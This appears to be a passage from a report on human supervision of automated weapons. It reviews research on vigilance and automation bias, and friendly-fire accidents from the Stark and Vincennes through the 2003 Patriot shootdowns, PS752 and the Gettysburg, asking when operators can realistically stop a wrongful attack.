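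A supervisor with a veto also has to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They explained its rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers and took them through imagined incidents. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of a problem, but waiting for evidence leaves little time to solve it. The warship's operator faces the same dilemma and has only seconds to decide.

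### Attention during a long watch

Mitchell and colleagues ran their simulation about four times faster than real time, to fit a strike that normally takes hours into thirty minutes. Their participants always had something to do, whereas operators of a real defence may watch an empty screen for most of a shift.

Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. Every few minutes the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. Most of the decline happened within the first hour.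 When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared.

A reliable weapon makes mistakes far less often than the pointer jumped in Mackworth's experiment, and rare events are harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A supervisor who catches 80 percent of the software's errors in an exercise with many errors in an afternoon may therefore catch a much smaller share when there is only one a year.

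The comparison with the warship is imperfect because a countdown alerts the operator to an attack, so the operator does not have to spot one on an otherwise unchanging display. Instead, the operator has to notice when a countdown, unlike the hundreds before it, is a mistake. A captain can limit the decline in attention by keeping watches short.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine without checking it enough. It can lead people to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or to act on a false warning. A person who is worse at a task than the software should usually defer to it, so following a machine is not in itself a bias. To identify bias, researchers need a comparison, such as how well people do the same task alone.

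In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation with students who also had a computer aid. The aid was usually right, and the experimenters told everyone the gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students who had it followed the instruction about 65 percent of the time.

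Experienced people make the same errors. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier et al., 1998), airline pilots on a simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the other instruments showed that the engine was normal. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft sooner and more accurately with reliable software than without it, but that their performance fell significantly when the software was imperfect. It fell slightly further when the software tended to miss conflicts than when it raised false alarms, though this difference was only marginally significant.

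Two experiments used tasks closer to choosing targets. Cummings described automation bias in 2004 in work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, where a computer recommended what to do. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman asked eighteen people to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. Some of the software only organised the relevant information, and some recommended which units to pair. The software was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

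When the software was right, people decided faster than they did alone. When the more reliable software was wrong, people given a recommendation made worse decisions than people given only information. Errors by the less reliable software hurt both groups' decisions. Rovira and her co-authors advise designers who cannot guarantee correct recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. On the warship, the word "missile" on the console is a conclusion, and an operator who also sees the object's height, speed and course has some means of doubting it.

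Better software may thus make each remaining error harder to catch. Because it also makes fewer errors, it does not necessarily kill more people, but a commander cannot assume that the supervisor will still catch the same share of errors as the weapon improves.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images that they had to classify as enemies or civilians, decided whether to launch a simulated strike, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's answers were random, but most participants changed their minds when it disagreed, which substantially reduced their accuracy. The images were hard to classify and the participants were not soldiers, so they had some reason to want help, but they had no evidence that the robot could provide it.

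Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on military automation bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. After their first answer, some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

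This pattern suggests that a short training course might make a sceptical operator too trusting. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone. They compared people who already differed in what they knew, so another difference between them may explain the result. They also surveyed the general public, who faced no countdown and no danger. A crew that has spent months with one system may understand well how it behaves without knowing much about AI in general.

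Training does not compensate for a confusing console. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how Airbus and Boeing design their cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It also recommends standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it. If the navy bought a misleading display, an inquiry that examines only whether the operator was careless will miss part of the cause.

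### How much people contribute and how responsible they feel

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model, which measures how much a human contributes to an outcome, assumes that the operator makes the best use of all available information. Real operators might trust the software too much or too little. They might also feel more or less responsible for an outcome than their influence on it warrants.

Douer and Meyer tested the model's predictions in two laboratory experiments, described in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). People sorted items into two categories with help from software that was sometimes better and sometimes worse at the task than they were. The experimenters compared the responsibility score the model predicted with the score calculated from people's choices and with how responsible people said they felt. The predictions correlated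 strongly with both other measures. When the software was better, people relied on it more, contributed less, and felt less responsible.

The one systematic exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on software that was much better than they were. They contributed more than was optimal according to the model, and the results were worse for it. This is a reason not to use the human contribution score as a target, since a navy could raise it by employing less capable operators.

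The experiments also cast doubt on whether giving people formal responsibility will make them feel responsible. If operators can tell that the software decides almost everything, a line in their job description may not change how they see their role. Douer and Meyer did not test this with weapons. Their participants made many similar choices, could learn how good the software was, and harmed nobody when they were wrong. People might feel much more responsible for a decision about a single airliner, even if the software left them little to contribute.

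### How quickly drivers take back control

The closest measurements of how quickly people might halt a weapon come from automated cars, which may ask a driver to take over at short notice. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter, Silvia Varotto and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average to respond, but the averages for individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. No comparable body of public data exists on how quickly people halt weapons.

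Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. The studies with slower averages also had more variation between drivers, and for a weapon with a fixed countdown that variation is as important as the average.

These figures probably understate how long a supervisor needs to stop a wrongful attack. A driver who is asked to take over knows that the car can no longer handle the situation and only has to respond. The countdown on the warship appears whether the attack is right or wrong, so the operator still has to work out which it is. The driver can also look through the windscreen, whereas the operator may have only the console. And researchers usually measure the time until the driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel, which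 may happen before the driver understands the situation.

In other ways the operator is better placed than the driver, because they are on duty, at the controls and expected to pay attention. A driver's response time is therefore best treated as a rough guide to how long it takes to notice and react, and the time needed for judgement must be added to it. In the earlier example of an object approaching the ship at 900 metres per second, the operator had five seconds, and an average driver's response would take more than half of that.

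### What helps people intervene

Clearer displays help supervisors, but adding more information can make them perform worse. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, people with the coloured timeline answered questions from their commanders significantly faster than people with the text table, which suggests they had more attention to spare. Adding warnings about future busy periods made performance worse in the busy mission. The warnings were fairly reliable for the next five minutes and much less reliable for ten or fifteen minutes ahead, but under stress people treated them all as equally certain. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this partly to the lack of any visual sign of uncertainty.

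John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested the effect of showing people how confident a computer aid is in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Flight instructors in a simulator used an aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. Some knew only its overall reliability, while others also saw its confidence from moment to moment. The second group stalled the aircraft less often and was more willing to reverse a decision when the aid turned out to be wrong. The equivalent on a warship would be a label showing how certain the software is that an object is a missile. This would not help if the software misidentified an airliner with high confidence.

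Alerts have a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request. But the drone operators heard a sound every time headquarters removed a target, and still let drones destroy eight of those targets. An alert also requires that a person or another system has already detected the problem. If the target is identified only by the software that misidentified it, nothing will trigger an alert.

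Another approach forces people to think before they see or accept the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some received it only if they asked. These three groups together followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice at once with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. People tended to dislike the methods that helped most. A forced wait is practical for a planned strike on a building, but during a twenty-second countdown it would use up the time a person needs to think.

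Letting people see a machine's mistakes during training seems to make them check its output more. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. Bahner and her co-authors warn that this training reduces the risk of misuse but does not remove it. A captain could easily arrange similar training by feeding the crew false labels in exercises.

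Adding a second supervisor may not reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and a colleague found in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000) that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the computer did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported problems. A captain standing behind the operator therefore cannot be counted as an independent check if both are reading the same screen.

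Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the remaining remedy, accountability, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors of both kinds. The result supports one part of the case for supervised weapons by suggesting that people who expect to answer for an attack will check it more carefully.

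Mosier and colleagues, however, had found that telling airline pilots they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more. Professionals may feel accountable on every flight, in which case another reminder would add little. Even when accountability makes people use the time they have, it does not give them more of it.

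### From the simulator to combat

Experimenters have to make the software fail often enough to collect data, and participants usually know they are in an experiment. Both conditions make people more alert than they would be on an uneventful patrol. But the drone operators had never worked with the system before and had two hours of training, whereas a ship's crew would have months. It is unclear which difference matters more, or whether they cancel out.

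The stakes differ even more. Participants in the drone experiment received $10 an hour, plus $50 for the best performer. If the warship's operator wrongly aborts a shot at a real missile, they and their shipmates may die. Fear could make the operator study the screen more closely or let every shot proceed. Researchers cannot ethically reproduce that choice in a laboratory. These experiments also have not reproduced an enemy who studies the crew's habits, sees that the crew has learned to spare airliners, and disguises a missile as one.

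A court that relies on an experiment also has to judge one person from an average. If one operator in five lets a wrongful attack through under the same conditions, an operator who does so may still have been careless. If nearly everyone does, as with the pilots and the false fire warning, it is hard to say that the operator fell below a reasonable standard. The same result counts against a commander who knew of it and put the operator in that position anyway.

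## Accidents in which a human could have stopped the weapon

In war, trained crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, or failed to defend themselves, when someone could have prevented it. The important facts about each accident are what mode the weapon was in, what the crew saw, how long they had, why nobody intervened, and whether anyone was punished. In most of these cases a human had to fire the weapon, so they also show how much protection requiring human consent gives.

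### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is an American air defence system. Each battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several missile launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates the batteries. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the launch. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

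Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's targets fly lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley describes this airspace as cluttered and ambiguous, whereas Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work in the air because the sky is orderly and predictable. Early studies Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual situations. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

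Crews began using it in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley recalls anecdotes about near misses with friendly aircraft, but there was no accident, and the Army left the war confident in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against this confidence, based on research into how people supervise machines. The Army did not act on the warning, and later reduced its crews' training and experience.

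### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They checked it with "identification friend or foe" (IFF), an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

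The board writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a human chose to fire. It calls the battery "autonomous" because the crew were working without a direct link to headquarters, not because the weapon made its own choices. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, describes the way Patriot batteries operated in this war as "largely automatic".

One minute is four times as long as the imaginary warship's operator has in a twenty-second countdown, after subtracting the delay in halting. But nearly everything the Patriot crew could check supported the wrong label:

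- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base met them.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a full picture of who was flying nearby.

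The crew could still have held fire, and they had enough time to do so. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so they had little reason to think they should wait.

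According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among the causes of the accident. This suggests that some responsibility lies with the people who wrote the rules, set the software's criteria and put the battery into service without its communications equipment, though the British summary does not name any of them.

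### The American F-16 and F/A-18

In a second incident, a Patriot battery wrongly tracked an American F-16. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* and the Defense Science Board both report that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked its radar. The battery did not shoot the aircraft down, and it is unclear whether it would have fired. If it was about to, the pilot prevented the shot by attacking what seemed to be an Iraqi battery.

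On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. By then commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

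Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. A similar mistake is possible in Trabucco's imagined drone strike, where an operator could believe that the weapon needs his consent to strike when he only has the power to veto it. While the launchers were on standby, they in effect needed human consent to fire, and the order to make them ready removed that requirement. The second look that commanders wanted therefore depended on everyone knowing the effect of this routine order.

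The official account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs. Investigators for U.S. Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, concluded that people at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the command centre had ordered the launch. Each site's report made people at the others more confident. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, although the published summary did not explain how.

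It is therefore still unclear whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the weapon fired by accident while under human veto. If Central Command is right, people ordered the shot because of a mistaken belief. In Central Command's account, involving more people made things worse, because three sites with similar equipment seemed to confirm one another. The pairs in Skitka and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem and did no better than individuals.

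An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement, because it thought there was enough evidence after launch to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Whether the board was right depends on how long the missile was in flight and what the director could see during that time. A director who had not meant to fire would first have had to work out why a missile was in the air.

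In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Rare mistakes in crowded skies

The Defense Science Board calculated that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day war, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very low rate of misidentification could lead to a death.

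Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, so when a battery fired, the chance that it was shooting at its own side was about 18 percent. Patriot's record looks excellent when measured against sorties, with one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 flights. The earlier calculation about rare errors assumed that 5 in every 1,000 attacks were wrong. Had anyone known the 18 percent figure at the time, Patriot's crews would have had far more reason to hesitate than the supervisor in that calculation.

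Two accidents are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and another month of war might have produced none or five. The panel judged eight of the nine engagements with real missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and those missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. A more hesitant crew might have saved White and the Tornado's crew but let a missile through.

### What crews needed to know

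After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team, which studied the accidents for the Army, found that the Army had trusted the system naively and prepared its crews badly for supervising it. The Army's own board criticised training that stressed "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews learned to follow procedures correctly but got too little practice with cases in which doing so would kill a friendly pilot.

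Hawley had warned about these problems eleven years earlier, so he may have been inclined to see the accidents as proof. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system, and his account fits the laboratory evidence on automation bias. In his view, a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but Hawley doubts that this is enough. Like the psychologists, he doubts that people can stay alert through long watches, and he adds that supervisors need deep knowledge of how the machine behaves. With more control, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have had another way to intervene, but they still would not have known that the symbol on their screen was a friendly aircraft.

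The Army then added checks before firing and taught operators to question the system's labels, using cases like those of 2003. But by 2017, according to Hawley, it had not lengthened training substantially, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes kept appearing in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Immediately after White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery then needed specific permission for each shot, which Hawley considers impractical against ballistic missiles because they often arrive too quickly. There were no more accidents, but there were also no more launches or missiles to intercept, so the rest of the war didn't test whether the new rule worked.

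### The Stark and the Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said it was a mistake. The Stark's crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour but did not think it would attack. They had left their Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at missiles by itself, on standby, so it did not fire. A lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it struck.

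The Navy's investigation blamed the captain, Glenn Brindel, and the officer directing the ship's defences that night for failing to recognise the threat and prepare for it. Both received reprimands and left the Navy. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, since the crew would probably have had to turn the ship to give the gun a clear view. But the decision that mattered, whether to use automatic mode, came before the attack, when there was plenty of time.

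A year later, another American crew made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system required the crew to approve the shot, and the captain, Will Rogers, did so.

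The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. An operator had also associated it with a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew radioed warnings and got no answer. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

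The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the mistake. People would have done better to rely more on the machine's measurements. Requiring a person's consent did not prevent the mistake because people he trusted had given him false information. There was enough time for someone to check the aircraft's altitude again.

The attack on the Stark probably influenced Rogers's decision to fire. After that attack, revised American rules stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Brindel's career ended because he had failed to defend the Stark. The Pentagon rejected a proposed letter of censure for one of the Vincennes's officers, and Rogers later received a medal for his service as the ship's captain. The rules and the treatment of the two captains favoured firing, whereas Chomanski worried about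 excessive caution.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. The airspace was still open to airliners.

The weapon was a Tor, a Russian-made short-range missile system that needed an operator to fire it. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had failed to realign the radar after moving the vehicle, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees and the airliner seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator tried to report the aircraft, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. The rules required approval before firing, but the operator fired without it less than a minute after detecting the aircraft,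 and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

The general in charge of the Guards' air defences said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The investigators' timeline suggests the operator had somewhat longer. Either way, the procedure required approval to fire, so the default should have been not to shoot. This safeguard failed because the operator was physically able to fire without approval.

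In April 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. Victims' families and the governments of countries that lost citizens rejected the trial as a sham that protected senior officials. The convictions show that a state can punish a crew for an unauthorised shot, but not that Iran punished the right people, since others had left the airspace open and relied on a communications network that failed.

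### The Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking the ships. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the first crew watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed just behind the other aircraft. Everyone survived. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

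As in the Vincennes case, people decided to shoot. The crew of USS Gettysburg had labelled the aircraft as unknown contacts and then took them for anti-ship missiles. Observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the voyage, but the people on watch did not know it was failing that night. The network that shares aircraft positions had also been unreliable. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots.

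The Patriot crew had likewise interpreted a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. In its report on Patriot, the Defense Science Board called for urgent repairs to military IFF and was puzzled that earlier warnings had produced so little. Two decades later, Navy officials said that the IFF software problem aboard the Gettysburg affected other ships too. If a system can fail without its users noticing, they may be reasonable to trust it, but they are much less able to correct a mistake than they seem.

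The first missile was probably beyond recall by the time anyone on the carrier understood the danger, but the ship fired the second within about a minute. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone writes that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. That was too late to protect the second aircraft, though an order within a few seconds might have done so.

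Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain most heavily, but also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. They judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, given all the information available, but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his choices. They also thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew in the weeks before the shot.

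The captain was not responsible for arranging all of that preparation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training and poor cohesion across the strike group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's total risk.

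The captain, Justin Hodges, left the post in January 2025. According to the Washington Times (2025), he had completed a standard two-year tour, and it is unclear from the public report whether the Navy removed him for his part in the accident. The Navy blacked out all other punishments, though a senior officer told reporters that it had held everyone involved accountable. The downed aircraft's crew had been upset by what they saw as a lack of accountability. Secret punishment may discipline the people involved, but the victims and the public cannot judge whether blame was assigned correctly.

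### The 2026 war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 has included more friendly fire, but no clear case yet of a human failing to stop a supervised weapon. American forces lost three F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which could mean another Patriot accident. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti fighter.

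An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) described conflicting early explanations, including an Iranian missile and another American F-16. Two days after the crash, the American military attributed it to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (*F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*, Scripps News, 2026). According to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), this finding is preliminary, and the Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire".

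If fighter pilots fired in both incidents, the incidents are examples of people misidentifying targets rather than failing to supervise a weapon. It remains unclear how much the pilots relied on their aircraft's software. That uncertainty and the changing explanations are reasons to wait for the inquiries before counting either incident for or against supervised weapons.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

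Inquiries are good at reconstructing what happened. Investigators can compare a ship's recorded data with its crew's memories, as they did with the Vincennes, and test whether a radio or an IFF set worked. They can sometimes determine what would have prevented the accident. The British board, for example, concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have stopped Patriot from classifying the Tornado as a missile.

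Accident investigations are less good at dividing responsibility between causes. The board that investigated the loss of the Tornado listed eight contributory factors. If removing any one of several would have saved the aircraft, it is not obvious how to calculate how much of the accident was the missile crew's fault. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the missed clues look clearer than they were at the time. And the armed forces that investigate these accidents often bought the equipment, wrote the rules and trained the crew.

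The record of punishments is similarly hard to interpret. Nobody was disciplined after the Patriot shootdowns, the cases closest to a supervised weapon. That may be fair to crews who followed their training, but investigators also criticized the rules, software and training, and nobody responsible for those is publicly known to have been punished. Nobody stood trial after the Kunduz hospital attack either.

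Accident reports also cannot show how often supervisors prevent mistakes, because they leave out the wrongful attacks that supervisors stopped. Three reported accidents could be a weapon's only errors, or its supervisors could have stopped 27 other wrongful attacks and so caught 90 percent of its errors. To tell the difference, armed forces would need to record each halt and find out whether it was right.

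*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the operator's role in the Vincennes case, the Patriot accidents, PS752 and the 2014 missile strike that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. Because all of these cases are failures, they can show how supervision breaks down, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Most successful interventions are known only from anecdotes. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning is famous partly because such stories rarely become public. Even the Gettysburg's targeting of a third F/A-18 became known only because the ship had fired at two others, and there might have been no investigation if it had held fire all night.

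Wrongful halts can be equally hard to find. If an operator wrongly stops a shot and the incoming missile misses anyway, there may be nothing to investigate. The Stark drew attention because 37 people died, not because its gun was on standby. A navy therefore cannot learn from the accidents whether its operators should intervene more or less often.

| Case | Mode or decision to fire | What the crew believed | Time to decide | Why nobody prevented it | Known punishment |
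|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Automatic gun on standby | The Iraqi aircraft would not attack | About an hour of warning, then seconds | Crew did not prepare the ship's defences | Reprimands for two officers, who left the Navy |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain approved the shot | An F-14 was descending towards the ship | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew misreported correct data during a gunfight | None |
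| Tornado, 2003 | Crew launched, under a largely automatic protocol | An anti-radiation missile was coming at them | About 1 minute | Broad software criteria, no IFF reply, training to trust the system | None |
| F-16, 2003 | Patriot did not shoot it down | Unclear | Unclear | The pilot attacked the radar first | Unclear |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic after an order to ready launchers (Hawley), or an ordered launch (Central Command) | A ballistic missile was coming | Unclear | Confusion over the mode, or reports that reinforced one another | None, despite a recommended reprimand |
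| PS752, 2020 | Operator fired without the required approval | A cruise missile was coming | Under 1 minute | Misaligned radar and failed communications | 13 years in prison for the commander, 1 to 3 years for nine others |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain decided to fire | Anti-ship missiles were coming | Unclear; about 1 minute between shots | Faulty IFF and data link, no prompt cease-fire order | Captain left the post, reason not public; other punishments secret |

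## How supervision works in weapons in use today

Inquiries describe cases where supervision failed. Routine supervision is harder to learn about, because armed forces keep the details secret and much of the published information comes from companies that sell the weapons. Public information still shows that a supervisor's chance to stop an attack differs greatly between a ship's guns, a circling drone and a list of targets on a screen.

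### Air defence: choosing the mode in advance

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, explains that the commander of a warship with the Aegis combat system chooses among "doctrines" for different expected threats rather than approving every interception. The doctrine determines which classes of target the system may engage, under what rules, and with how much autonomy. Some settings leave the decision to fire to a person, as on the Vincennes.

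*Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study by the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, describes how a typical air defence system compares each object with zones in which it may fire. These zones depend on the civilian and friendly flight paths loaded into the system, so an airliner's safety may depend on whether someone loaded the correct ones. As with Patriot, the crew chooses a mode in which the system either waits for approval or fires by itself.

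Carey likes this arrangement because commanders choose the setting deliberately, at human speed, and leave a record of their choice. An inquiry can ask who chose the setting and what they knew. But the choice gets out of date. Bode and Watts credit the researcher Maya Brehm with pointing out that it matters how long a system runs in automatic mode, and how many targets it can engage, before a human next decides.

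Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. They could not watch crews at work, so they measured human control indirectly, by how many targets a system can handle at once and how quickly it can fire after detecting one in automatic mode. For many short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir-S1, the reported response time is about six seconds. If an operator took three seconds to react, like the average driver, and the halt took one second to work, two seconds would remain to identify the object.

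This figure is the shortest time in which the system can fire, so it does not show how long an operator usually has. An operator may have much longer when the radar detects a slow object far away. But the figure does show that the time condition often fails against the threats navies bought these weapons to stop.

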